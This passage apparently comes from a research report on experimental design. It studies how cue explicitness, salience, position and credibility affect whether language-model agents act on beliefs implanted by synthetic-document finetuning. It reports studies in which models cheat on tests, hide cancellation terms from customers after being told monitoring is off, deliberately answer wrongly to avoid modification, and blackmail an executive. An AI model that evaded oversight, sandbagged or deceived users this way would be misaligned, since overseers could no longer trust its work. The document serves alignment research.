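A cue can easily give the answer away by accident. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo then used a challenge prompt, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" Jo concedes that this is a leading question and that "Are you sure?" would better isolate the model's ability to correct itself. A recall prompt asking what the Act says about loops would have the same fault, because it would single out one of the two ways to build a list.

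Some cues are designed to supply part of the answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test that gives a model only the first token of an answer and has it produce the rest. The control uses wrong first tokens that are as likely as the correct one and fit the same type of answer. An experimenter who left a half-finished comment about the Act in the code would need a similar control, where the comment starts to describe a loop in some runs and a comprehension in others.

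### Why stating the fact ends the test

If the release notes state the requirement, an agent can follow it without having learned anything about the Act. Suppose, as an invented example, that when the notes only name the Act, the copy trained to believe the Act requires loops writes them in 60 percent of runs, and the copy trained on the opposite belief writes them in 25 percent. When the notes also state that the Act requires loops, the rates rise to 90 and 88 percent, and the contrastive gap falls from 1.50 to 0.20 in log-odds.

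When the cue states the fact, what each copy learned makes almost no difference. An experimenter who looked only at the first copy might think that the agent was relying more on its training, because that copy's rate rises from 60 to 90 percent. Only cues less explicit than the stated fact can measure the use of trained knowledge, but stating the fact is still useful as a control.

If the gap stayed large after the notes stated the requirement, the second copy would be acting on its training over the file. The result would then show how well the belief withstands contrary text rather than how noticeable the cue is.

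### Three explanations of unused knowledge

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives three possible reasons why a model might fail to use what it seems to know. The model may lack the capacity, it may have the capacity but not use it unprompted, or it may represent the relevant information without this affecting its choice of action. The book is discussing theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and want, but the same reasons apply to a trained fact.

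One of its examples is a coordination game in which each player prefers a different outcome, but both would rather agree than not. GPT-4 could state that taking turns solves the problem, but did not take turns when it played. Prompting models to reason explicitly about the social situation helped in games like this, which van Duijn and colleagues take as evidence that the models have the capacity but don't use it. They suggest that models may draw on such knowledge only when the context looks like a test of it.

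In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) compared how well models did in games with how well a rational player would have done using the models' own predictions. The models did far worse. Some predicted their partner's moves nearly as well as a simple program that counts past moves, but none came close to that program's results in play. The models included the now very old Llama 2 family. The comparison also can't show whether the models made no predictions during play or made them and ignored them.

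### Recognizing what someone knows and using it

Reminders help to answer that question. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 models on 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes it to the supermarket cashier. The model is asked whether Mary knows about the mould and whether she will pay or report it. It is then told that she paid and asked whether that was reasonable. The story is in the prompt, but the knowledge that nobody can see through the can comes from training.

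GPT-4o correctly answered 95.6 percent of questions about the character's awareness, 49.5 percent about behaviour and 15.3 percent about reasonableness. Guessing would score 50 percent on each kind of question, so the last figure suggests a consistent error. The model probably judged people like Mary as if they knew what the reader knows. GPT-5 did better but had the same weakness, scoring 98.5, 64.4 and 40.0 percent. DeepSeek-R1 had a smaller gap, scoring 97.3, 73.8 and 65.8 percent.

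Gu and colleagues then tried three kinds of help on three models: a system prompt telling the model to consider everyone's mental state, a reminder that put the question about awareness and the model's own answer into the prompt, and an instruction to think step by step. The table gives the results for the first two.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour, no help | Behaviour, told to consider mental states | Behaviour, reminded of its answer |
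|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 47.3% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 64.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 68.9% | 96.9% |

The system prompt is similar to a recall prompt, and it made little difference. The reminder is similar to a stated fact, but the fact comes from the model itself, so the large improvement supports the explanation that models have the knowledge but don't use it unprompted. As Gu and colleagues point out, though, the reminder also alerts the model that mental states may be relevant.

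The reminder helped less with judgements of reasonableness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 24.9 to 84.1 percent, but GPT-4o reached only 42.2 percent and Llama 25.8 percent. Having the right answer about awareness in the prompt was not enough for those two models, so they were also failing at some step after recall.

Telling models to think step by step raised GPT-4o's score on predicting behaviour to 62.8 percent but slightly lowered Llama's, to 57.2 percent. Longer reasoning helps only if the relevant fact comes up in it. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control, without considering that the neighbour had no way to know about the snake.

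*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) repeated the test on smaller open-weight models. A reminder raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on behaviour questions from 28.9 to 63.2 percent. Solved examples in the prompt raised it to 66.0 percent but lowered accuracy on reasonableness questions from 26.2 to 14.0 percent, a loss that an average over both kinds of question would have hidden.

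Saxena and colleagues found a very different pattern on DynToM, a test about how people's mental states change over time. Even with a table of the correct mental states in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B rose only from 35.7 to 42.2 percent and Llama from 19.7 to 22.0 percent. GPT-oss-20B went from 13.0 to 14.5 percent, about what guessing among seven or eight answers would give. The models seem to have trouble using the information even when they have it. The researchers caution that even if a model improves with help, it may have lacked some of the knowledge it needed. If it fails with help, it may still have the capacity, since another kind of help might work.

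### Asking for recall before action

A general instruction to think seems to add little to a model's recall of facts stored in its weights. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that "think step-by-step" improved recall by 0.8 percent on average across four models and two sets of questions. Preventing the models from reasoning reduced recall by 6.9 percent. The questions asked for the facts directly, so these figures don't show how often a model would think of a fact while working on another task.

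The car-wash problem is closer to that situation, because nobody asks the model whether the car has to be at the car wash. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, built 100 such scenarios, each in one version where the unstated condition applies and one where it doesn't. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk. If C is the action that the condition calls for, such as driving, a model's selectivity is

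S = P(C | condition applies) − P(C | condition absent).

A model that always answers "drive" scores zero. The measure resembles the contrastive gap, but it varies the facts of the task and keeps the model's beliefs fixed.

They then added prompts to list the necessary conditions for the goal, break the goal into steps, or simply think step by step. Only one of twelve planned comparisons across four models showed a reliable improvement in selectivity, and it was small (0.04, for DeepSeek-R1). Listing conditions barely changed GPT-5.4's behavior where the condition applied, but made it act on an absent condition 4.9 percentage points more often. For DeepSeek-R1, a prompt to imagine that the most important resource was unavailable cut selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53.

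A recall prompt can therefore make a model apply a rule more often without making it better at recognizing when the rule applies. The same could happen with the coding agent, so if it writes more loops after being asked to recall the Act, the experimenter should check whether it also writes more in the test scripts that the Act exempts.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) found much greater harm from the same kind of prompt. Averaged over ten models, listing conditions raised accuracy by 4 percentage points where the condition applied and lowered it by about 38 points where it didn't. Some of the extra harm may come from the scoring, which was done by a single language model. In *The Model Says Walk*, a judge that had been told the condition marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in the versions where the condition was absent. The smaller effects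 are more trustworthy because the model in those tests chose between two labelled options and a simple program read its choice.

There is less evidence from models in realistic working conditions. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested a structured reasoning prompt on the car-wash question with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On its own, the prompt produced the right answer in all 100 runs of a follow-up check. Inside two longer system prompts, like those companies use in products, it did so in 0 of 20 runs with one and 6 of 20 with the other. In the latter setting, 7 runs mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only 2 of them recommended driving. The samples are small, but they show that a model can mention the relevant fact and still recommend the wrong action.

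### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations predict different results on the ladder. The table gives invented rates of loops for an agent whose documents said the Act requires them. The last column shows how often the agent correctly states the requirement in response to the recall prompt.

| Explanation | No cue | Indirect sign | Topic named | Recall prompt | Fact stated | Action requested | Correct recall |
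|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge missing | 20% | 20% | 21% | 22% | 88% | 97% | 5% |
| Not used unprompted | 20% | 24% | 45% | 84% | 88% | 97% | 95% |
| Not connected to action | 20% | 21% | 23% | 26% | 30% | 97% | 95% |

If the agent doesn't know the requirement, pointing to it has no effect, and the rate at which the agent acts on it jumps only when the notes state it. If the agent knows the requirement but doesn't think of it, most of the increase comes earlier, when the notes name the Act or ask the agent to recall it. If recalling the requirement doesn't affect what the agent does, even stating it has little effect, and only a direct request works.

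Two ratios summarize the patterns. Let n, r, f and a be the rates with no cue, the recall prompt, the stated fact and the requested action. The share of the stated fact's effect that the recall prompt achieves is

(r − n)/(f − n),

and the share of the request's effect that the stated fact achieves is

(f − n)/(a − n).

When the knowledge is missing, the ratios are 2/68 = 0.03 and 68/77 = 0.88. When the knowledge goes unused, they are 64/68 = 0.94 and 0.88. In the last row, they are 6/10 = 0.60 and 10/77 = 0.13. The 0.60 means very little because it is a ratio of two small differences, so the experimenter should look at the second ratio first.

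"Capacity" can also mean the skill the action requires. If the Act required a formal proof for each function and the agent couldn't write one, the rate would stay near zero on every rung, including the direct request. Loops avoid this problem, which is one reason they make a good test case.

The pattern in the last row could also arise because the agent connects the law to its code but decides that complying isn't worth the trouble. Similarly, the late o3 checkpoint recalled what the leadership wanted and broke its promise anyway. To check this, the experimenter can state the requirement and add that the release will fail if the code breaks the Act. If the agent then complies, it had already made the connection but given the law too little weight.

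Evidence from inside the models is ambiguous so far. Li, Krishnan and Padman trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a hidden condition applied, with 94.5 percent accuracy for Qwen3-14B and 88.0 percent for GPT-OSS-20B. They then copied an activation from a run in which the prompt stated the condition into a run in which the prompt omitted it. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the odds of the right answer over the tempting wrong one by a factor of about 590. It had no effect in GPT-OSS-20B, and the researchers conclude that this model represents the condition without using it.

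However, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 76.5 to 94.1 percent when the prompt stated the condition, so the information can clearly affect its decision somehow. The researchers copied the activation at only one layer, and they acknowledge that changing several layers might have worked. On the ladder, this model looks more like one that fails to use its knowledge unprompted.

### Which rungs to compare

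Explicitness is the most confounded cue property, because making a cue more explicit usually changes three things at once. A sentence stating that the Act requires loops gives the agent information, suggests that someone thought the rule was worth writing down, and reads somewhat like an instruction. A very explicit cue may also make a model suspect that it is being tested. Rewording a cue to make it more explicit can also change the question by accident. In an earlier set of car-wash prompts, the most explicit version asked how to get the car there instead of whether to walk or drive. Li, Zhang and colleagues themselves call those variants confounded.

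The fairest comparison is between the indirect sign and the Act's name. "This service falls under EU software law" and "This service falls under the Digital Code Clarity Act" have the same form, and neither states the requirement or tells the agent to do anything. But the indirect version requires the agent to think of the right law among several, and the experimenter can check how hard that is with direct questions, as with reworded cues.

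Comparing no cue with the indirect sign is reasonable if the version without a cue also mentions a law, such as one on shipping fees. Otherwise the legal tone alone might change how the agent writes code. The filler must not affect the results itself, and that can't be assumed. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Llama 4 scored 79.2 percent on the original scenarios, 92.6 percent with the condition stated and 63.2 percent with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Stating the condition therefore raised the score by 29 points over the filler version but only 13 over the original, so a report should give all three figures. In *The Model Says Walk*, where people had checked the added clauses, irrelevant ones changed results by at most 2.3 points.

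Going from the Act's name to the recall prompt adds an instruction, but the experimenter can include an instruction in both versions. Both files would name the Act. One would tell the agent to recall what it knows about the company's servers before writing code, and the other would tell it to recall what it knows about the Act. The comparison would then measure the effect of asking the agent to recall the Act, which is a stronger cue than making its name easier to notice.

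The other two steps are unsuitable for measuring salience. The step from the recall prompt to the stated fact shows how much worse the agent does when it has to remember the requirement. The step from the stated fact to the request shows how much more readily the agent follows a request than a law.

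## When a conspicuous cue is read as a test or an instruction

Making a cue more noticeable can make an agent less likely to act on its trained knowledge. Suppose the sentence about the Digital Code Clarity Act appears in capitals in a banner at the start of the task. The agent will almost certainly notice it, but may decide that someone is testing it, disbelieve the sentence, and write fewer loops. Or it may take the banner as a hint to write especially careful code, and write more loops without recalling anything about the Act. The number of loops alone therefore can't show how often the cue led the agent to use its trained knowledge.

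### Demand effects in people and in models

Psychologists had this problem with human subjects first. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) examined what Orne called demand characteristics, the cues participants use to work out what an experiment is about. A demand effect is the change in their behaviour when they act on that guess. In a later note on the paper, *This Week's Citation Classic*, Orne (1979) stressed that a subject is an active participant whose view of the whole situation may profoundly affect what he does. According to Simply Psychology's *Demand Characteristics In Psychology*, people in one of his studies spent hours on a pointless paper-tearing task simply because it was "an experiment".

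Orne also had people pretend to be hypnotized. These simulators saw the same cues as the hypnotized subjects, so where both groups behaved alike, the cues alone could explain the behaviour. The no-belief control works in much the same way, though it can't reveal suspicion that arises because a trained copy recalls the Act and treats its mention in the notes as odd.

The related concept for language models is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to infer that someone is evaluating it. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, found that writing style alone can trigger this inference. They paired programming questions with paragraphs written either like an AI researcher, with technical vocabulary and citations, or like an ordinary user. The researcher style made models 13 to 27 percentage points more likely to classify the interaction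 as an evaluation. Even when the system prompt told the models they were deployed, they chose "evaluation" 15 to 55 percent of the time. In three pairs of models, the version that reasons before answering did so 9 to 31 points more often than the version that doesn't.

These figures concern text in the prompt, and they probably overstate how readily models become suspicious on their own. The models were asked to judge whether they were in an evaluation, and a model can answer that without having considered it before. Still, the figures suggest that the style of a formal legal notice could make a model suspicious, whatever the notice says about the Act.

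Baek and colleagues also argue that some misbehaviour in safety tests is a demand effect, in which a model acts out what it thinks AI researchers hope to see. The usual explanation is that the model deceives its evaluators to protect its own goals. Baek and colleagues could not distinguish between the two explanations by measuring the model's internal activations.

Højmark and colleagues give three examples of models that read about a grader's preference in the prompt and suspected a test. One model wrote that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Another called the grader's preference a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and users as a test and submitted the code that users preferred. The researchers hand-picked these examples, so the examples don't show how common such reactions are. But all three models had clearly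 noticed the preference, so making it more prominent would not have helped.

### A notice that nobody is watching

Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, looked for models that behave well only because they think someone is watching. They put a notice in the prompt saying that monitoring was off, then used SDF to make the notice more credible. They recorded separately whether a model believed the notice and whether it acted on it. The notice was the same before and after training, so the study varied how credible the cue was, not how noticeable it was.

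None of the 13 open-weight models they first examined reliably hid a goal from its overseers. For most of their experiments, they therefore wrote system prompts giving a model a goal its developers opposed and instructing it to pursue that goal only when nobody was watching. They also included a warning that evaluators sometimes pretend nobody is watching. This warning encourages the model to be suspicious, so the results don't show how often an ordinary coding agent would distrust a release note.

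In one experiment, DeepSeek V3.1 worked on five coding tasks adapted from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions. Each task had four tests, one with a wrong expected answer, so the model could pass all four only by hard-coding that answer against the user's instructions. A notice in the changelog listed the program that checks for such cheating as out of service. The synthetic documents described these notices as records that evaluators cannot edit, and explained that nobody reviews the work later. A language model then sorted the runs by whether DeepSeek's reasoning accepted or doubted the notice.

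| What the model did, out of 100 runs | Before SDF | After SDF |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the notice and cheated | 16 | 56 |
| Accepted the notice and did not cheat | 32 | 28 |
| Doubted the notice and cheated | 0 | 0 |
| Doubted the notice and did not cheat | 42 | 8 |
| Missed the notice or was unclear, and cheated | 0 | 1 |
| Missed the notice or was unclear, and did not cheat | 10 | 6 |
| Not scored | 0 | 1 |

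After SDF, acceptance rose from 48 to 84 percent, and the share of accepting runs that cheated rose from 33 to 67 percent. Multiplying the two rates gives a total cheating rate of 16 percent before SDF (0.48 × 0.33) and 56 percent after it (0.84 × 0.67). The reported totals are 16 and 58 percent. The second is slightly higher because it includes one unclear run that cheated and leaves out the run without a score, giving 57 out of 99.

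Greater acceptance accounts for only part of the increase. If acceptance had risen but accepting runs had cheated at the same rate as before, the total would have been 28 percent. One possible reason for the rest is that "accepted" covers everything from mild confidence to certainty, and SDF may have made the model more certain. The documents also gave the model a stronger reason to cheat by explaining that during an outage, cheating that passes the tests earns credit, while honest code that fails one earns none. They therefore affected both the credibility and relevance stages between cue and action.

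In a simpler test without this complication, Kimi K2.6 played a sales assistant that could sell more subscriptions by hiding the cancellation terms. It accepted the notice in 12 percent of runs before SDF and 90 percent afterwards. It hid the terms in nearly all the runs where it accepted the notice (11 of 12 before SDF, 89 of 90 after), so its behaviour changed almost entirely because it accepted the notice more often.

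Kimi K2.6 also did data-analysis tasks in which the honest result missed a target. Haroen and colleagues wrote two notices with different explanations for the lack of monitoring. In one, a monitor called VERALIGN was being moved, and in the other, a monitor called PARALLAX had been switched off because of privacy rules. They trained one copy of the model on documents about VERALIGN and another on documents about PARALLAX. When the documents matched the notice, cheating rose by 24 points for VERALIGN and 45 points for PARALLAX. With mismatched documents, neither copy changed significantly, so SDF had not simply made the model less suspicious. The notices differed in both wording and explanation, though, so the result doesn't show which of these the model responded to.

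These increases occurred when the notice appeared as a banner in the output of an analysis script. When it was a comment at the top of the script, SDF made no significant difference. About 10 percent of runs never displayed the script and so missed the comment, too few to explain the result. In its reasoning, the model discounted the comment, partly because the developers could have written it. It more readily treated the banner, which was also more visible, as a fact about the computer it was working on.

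Another experiment tested whether an implanted belief carries over to different wording. Kimi K2.6 read a note saying that its data-analysis questions measured dangerous capabilities and that a high score would lead to its modification. SDF on documents supporting this claim raised the rate of deliberate wrong answers from 43 to 96 percent. Across six variants that changed the organization, the note or both, the rate rose from 47 to 86 percent. Without a note, the model never gave wrong answers on purpose. The variants still described the same kind of test, which may be why the belief carried over to them more readily than from one monitor to the other.

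SDF also had effects that didn't depend on the notice. On two tasks from EvilGenie, another coding benchmark, SDF raised cheating from 3 to 32 percent when the monitor was reported as active. With the outage notice, cheating rose from 39 to 100 percent of scored attempts. Without the monitored version for comparison, the whole increase under the outage notice would have looked like an effect of believing the notice.

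### A fact followed as an instruction

An agent may also act on a cue without believing what it says. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make a model treat any statement in a marked section of its system prompt as something it already knew. Ordinary SDF needs a new training run for every invented fact. Their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, trains a single model on documents about many false facts, with the fact each document assumes placed before it. As with DOCTAG, the model isn't trained to predict the text in front of the document. They then put new false facts in the marked section, so the weights hold only the tendency to believe such facts.

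The belief rate is the share of responses that act on the fact without citing the prompt as its source in the reasoning or the answer. This excludes responses in which the model writes "according to the provided facts" and then acts on them. In one comparison, the original Qwen3-8B acted on the fact in 30 percent of responses but did so without citing the prompt in only 8 percent.

On simple questions about the facts, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The model cited the prompt more often when it had a practical task, such as debugging code, and when the fact concerned an event after its knowledge cutoff. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the facts about 90 percent of the time after training, but it acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20 percent of the time, so it was mostly following the prompt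 openly.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward responses that acted on the fact without citing the prompt. This raised the belief rate further on several tests, but the rate became less informative because a model might have learned only to stop mentioning the prompt. Before this training, a model had no particular incentive to hide where a fact came from, so a missing citation was some evidence of belief. In one early training run, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 by writing almost no reasoning, which left little room for a citation.

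The researchers therefore also examined the model's activations using the Jacobian lens, a method that translates them into words, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". Just after a false fact in the marked section, the original model averaged 0.53 such words among the top ten, and the model trained with prompt-conditioned SDF averaged 0.01. This is evidence that the trained model wasn't internally treating the fact as false. But training also reduced the count for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so part of the change may be a weaker tendency to register any falsehood in the system prompt.

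In a blackmail scenario, they also compared giving the model a goal as an instruction with stating the same goal as a fact about the model. The goal was to achieve business results without much concern for ethics. The model blackmailed an executive in 11 of 60 runs with no stated goal, 14 of 60 when the marked section stated the goal as a fact, and 23 of 60 when the system prompt gave the goal as an instruction. The samples are small, but phrasing the goal as an instruction appears to have had a considerable effect of its own. Cues about the Act should therefore state that the law applies, without addressing the agent.

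### When the response turns down

Let n be the probability that the agent notices a cue and recalls the knowledge, c the probability that it then takes the cue as genuine, and k the probability that it gets through the remaining stages. The rate at which it acts on the knowledge is

r = n × c × k.

If k stays fixed, a more conspicuous cue raises r only if n grows by a larger factor than c shrinks. Once the agent notices the cue almost every time, n can barely grow, so any further loss of credibility lowers r. The following figures are invented and use k = 0.8.

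| Presentation of the sentence about the Act | Notices and recalls | Takes it as genuine | Acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the release notes | 30% | 98% | 24% |
| Top of the release notes | 60% | 95% | 46% |
| Legal header in every file | 85% | 90% | 61% |
| Banner in capitals | 97% | 60% | 47% |
| Banner after every command | 99% | 35% | 28% |

An experimenter who tested only the first and last versions would see 24 and 28 percent and conclude that salience hardly matters. Placing the sentence at the top of the notes and using the banner in capitals also give almost the same rate, but the agent usually fails at different stages. When the sentence is at the top of the notes, the agent often doesn't notice it or doesn't recall the law, whereas with the banner it often doesn't believe what it reads.

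This downturn is a prediction, because neither Haroen and colleagues nor Sutradhar and Roger varied conspicuousness in graded steps. The banner and script comment also show that a cue can become more visible without becoming less credible. Experimenters should include at least one cue that the agent can hardly miss, and should not assume that the curve only goes up.

Comparing the two copies with opposite beliefs helps identify what went wrong. If a conspicuous cue makes both copies doubt that the Act applies, the contrastive gap shrinks towards zero. If they treat the cue as a trap and do the opposite of what they learned, the gap becomes negative. If they take it as a general request for careful code, both may write more loops while the gap stays about the same.

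Experimenters can also try to keep the cue credible. The synthetic documents for both copies could explain that a build tool adds a legal header to every file of a covered service, much as Haroen and colleagues' documents explained where their notices came from. A header would then be an ordinary part of the agent's surroundings. The documents would also teach the agent to associate such headers with the Act, so every version of the cue should have the same header format.

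### Recording doubt and citation

For each run, the experimenter should record whether the agent noticed the cue, whether it doubted the cue, and what source it gave for the requirement. A single label such as "mentioned the Act" would group very different cases together. In the examples below, the notes name the Act but don't state what it requires.

| What the agent writes | Noticed the cue | Doubted it | Source given for the requirement |
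|---|---|---|---|
| "The notes mention the Act, and I know it requires loops." | Yes | No | Its own knowledge |
| "The notes tell me to use loops." | Yes | No | The notes, wrongly |
| "Why would release notes mention a law? This may be a test." | Yes | Yes | None |
| Nothing about the Act or the notes | Unknown | Unknown | None |

The agent in the first example cites the notes as evidence that the law applies, which is how the cue is supposed to work. A rule that excluded every run in which the agent mentions the prompt would wrongly discard this one.

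Models do misattribute what they learned in training, as in the second example. In the run where a late o3 checkpoint broke its promise, the model attributed the leadership's views to a "doc snippet" in the earlier scenario description. The prompt contained no such snippet, and the model was remembering the synthetic documents. Anyone who accepted the citation would have counted trained knowledge as text from the prompt, so whoever codes the runs should check whether the cited text exists.

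These codes are only as reliable as the written reasoning they are based on. On ImpossibleBench, none of the 50 runs that voiced doubt cheated, so what the model wrote about the notice was closely related to what it did. This doesn't prove that the doubt caused the decision, because a model may choose an action first and then write reasons for it, as Okcu and colleagues' interrupted runs suggest. On Haroen and colleagues' other tests, a few runs voiced doubt and misbehaved anyway.

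It is harder to interpret a model's reasoning when it expresses no doubts. In another experiment, Haroen and colleagues used a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to seek reward. After SDF, this model hid cancellation terms and similar drawbacks from customers in 33 percent of unmonitored runs, up from 9 percent, but its reasoning rarely cited the facts it had learned. After training on unrelated documents instead, the rate was 16 percent, within the margin of error of the original rate. The model was therefore probably using facts that it seldom wrote down, and it could also have doubts that it doesn't write down.

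SDF can also remove the reasoning that these codes depend on. With the standard recipe, Haroen and colleagues found that models often wrote much less in the safety tests, and sometimes nothing at all, while their scores on ordinary capability tests hardly changed. Fewer expressed doubts after SDF might therefore mean only that the model stopped writing down its reasoning. The researchers mostly prevented this loss by adding training steps that kept the model's responses to a separate set of questions close to those of the original model. Experimenters who code doubt should at least compare the length of the reasoning before and after SDF, and across versions of the cue.

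Evidence on whether voiced suspicion affects behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews one study that found only a limited effect in open-weight reasoning models and two that found larger effects. In one of those two, reasoning about being evaluated made models less likely to take covert actions. The review also describes models that, after SDF on documents about how evaluations work, scored as safer without ever voicing suspicion. To test the effect in the coding agent, an experimenter could insert a sentence of doubt into its reasoning in some runs and a neutral sentence in others, then compare the code.

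Another option is to look for suspicion in the code. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes work on a model whose type hints, optional labels for the kind of data a Python function handles, are a sign that it thinks it is being evaluated. Researchers looked for cases where the model wrote the hints but voiced no suspicion. Baek and colleagues produced a similar signal by asking models to add type hints if they suspected an evaluation. Such a request would tell the coding agent that it might be in a test, so it should be kept out of the runs that measure how often the agent acts on its knowledge of the Act and used in separate ones.

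## Position: where and when the cue appears

An experimenter can vary the salience of the sentence about the Digital Code Clarity Act by moving it, which keeps the wording the same. But moving a cue can change four things.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Place in the text | The sentence is near the top or in the middle of the release notes |
| Distance from the decision | 2,000 or 30,000 tokens lie between the sentence and the new function |
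| Place in the order of steps | The agent opens the notes in its second step or its ninth |
| Source | The sentence is in the system prompt, the user's message, a file or a command's output |

Place and distance are tied together. If b tokens come before the sentence and a tokens lie between it and the decision, the prompt has a length of about

n = a + b.

If the prompt length is fixed, moving the cue sentence 5,000 tokens towards the start also moves it 5,000 tokens further from the decision. Adding text before the cue keeps that distance constant but makes the prompt longer. An experiment therefore can't change the cue's distance from the start, its distance from the decision, or the prompt length without changing at least one of the other two.

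The order of steps affects what the agent does as well as what it remembers. An agent that reads about the Act early may open different files afterwards. If it reads about the Act after writing the function, complying is harder because it has to rewrite working code. In every version, the agent should therefore see the sentence about the Act before it writes the function.

### Source and authority

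Changing a cue's source changes its authority as well as its salience. McMillan (2026) reviews a proposal to train models to rank instructions, with the system prompt first, the user second and tool results last, in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*. Another study in the same review found that such rankings were unreliable and that models responded more to signs of social authority and expertise. Either way, the model gives the same words different weight depending on who seems to have written them.

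The sentence about the Act is a statement, not an instruction, so a ranking of instructions may not apply to it directly. But an agent may be more likely to treat a statement as true if it comes from the company that deployed the agent than if it comes from an old file. Kimi K2.6, for example, gave more weight to a banner in a script's output than to a comment in the script. Moving the sentence to the system prompt would also put it at the start of the text and make it available from the first step, so all four components would change at once.

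### The original U-shaped curve

The best-known evidence on the effect of position in a text comes from models that are now very old. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. One passage contained the answer, and the others were relevant but did not contain it. The researchers varied the position of the answer passage, and accuracy was usually highest when it came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle.

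GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3 percent of questions correctly when it saw only the answer passage, and 56.1 percent with no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer passage in the worst position, it scored below 56.1 percent. It would have done better by relying on its weights, though the prompt told it to use only the passages.

A simpler test asked models to look up a random identifier in a list of up to 300 pairs. Claude 1.3 was almost perfect, but GPT-3.5-Turbo again did worst when the identifier was in the middle of the list. Putting the question before the list as well as after it made lookup nearly perfect. The same change hardly affected the results with Wikipedia passages, where accuracy still depended on the answer's position.

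Search engines list the most relevant results first, so a model might reasonably give less weight to passages further down. Liu and colleagues checked this by shuffling the other passages and telling the model the order was random. The trends were the same, which suggests the model wasn't making a reasoned guess about importance. It could still have been following a habit that the instruction didn't change.

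### Newer models

Position still matters in many newer models, but its effect varies considerably. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favoured text near the end of the prompt. In long prompts, they often did better with facts in the middle than at the start.

In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 found literal facts almost perfectly at every depth. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a pronounced U-shaped curve, and its accuracy on logical inferences fell to nearly 50 percent in the middle. GPT-5 mini began to fail in the middle and later parts of long prompts when the prompt included an instruction not to make things up, so an instruction unrelated to position can create a position effect.

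The effect of position also depends on the task. *MGAL* (2026) found the usual weakness in the middle on word-level and paragraph-level tasks, but most models did best in the middle when they had to restore a missing sentence. The paper attributes this to surface overlap and simple connecting words rather than to a better understanding of the middle. In a cue experiment, the text around a sentence can therefore produce what looks like an effect of its position.

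### Less attention or less importance

Moving a cue to the middle of a text reduces its salience if the model overlooks the middle. It also reduces the cue's apparent relevance if the model has learned that the middle seldom matters. Researchers have proposed explanations of both kinds.

Chowdhury (2026) argues in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* that the curve exists before any training. Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the start of a prompt can influence everything after it, through many layers of the network. The final token has a direct path to the output. In Chowdhury's mathematical model, the influence of the middle is of order 1/(H − 1)!, where H is the number of layers. Chowdhury also compared untrained and trained networks and concluded that standard training doesn't remove the dip in the middle. The nearly flat results for Gemini and DeepSeek show that a finished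 model can still find facts there.

A later paper with the same short title, *Lost in the Middle* (2025), traces the U-shaped curve to the training tasks. Training on tasks that required models to recall information over long stretches favoured the start, training on tasks that mostly required recent information favoured the end, and training on both produced the curve.

*Make Position Uninformative* (2026) treats a document's position as possible evidence that it contains the answer. Using that evidence is the best strategy only if the answer is more likely to be in some positions than others during training. The researchers put the answer document in a random position among 20 and trained a small set of additional weights to give the answer the model gave when it saw that document alone. Accuracy at the worst position improved. This fits the idea that models learn where to expect answers,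 but the training may instead have just made them attend more to the middle.

*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) provides the most direct support for an effect of attention. Increasing Qwen3 models' attention to roughly the 5th to 25th passages raised accuracy at those positions enough to invert the curve of accuracy by position. The text was the same, so the models must have been able to use those passages when they attended to them. Increasing attention to every passage sometimes made the weakness in the middle slightly worse.

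### Place in a file and order of steps

McMillan examined both a rule's position in a file and the order of a coding agent's steps. A file of project rules required Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the file, the agent never used the comment in the 524 functions it wrote. With a 250-line file, the position of the rule made little difference.

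| Line containing the rule | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67.7% |
| 63 | 63.2% |
| 128 | 64.0% |
| 187 | 64.0% |
| 250 | 61.8% |

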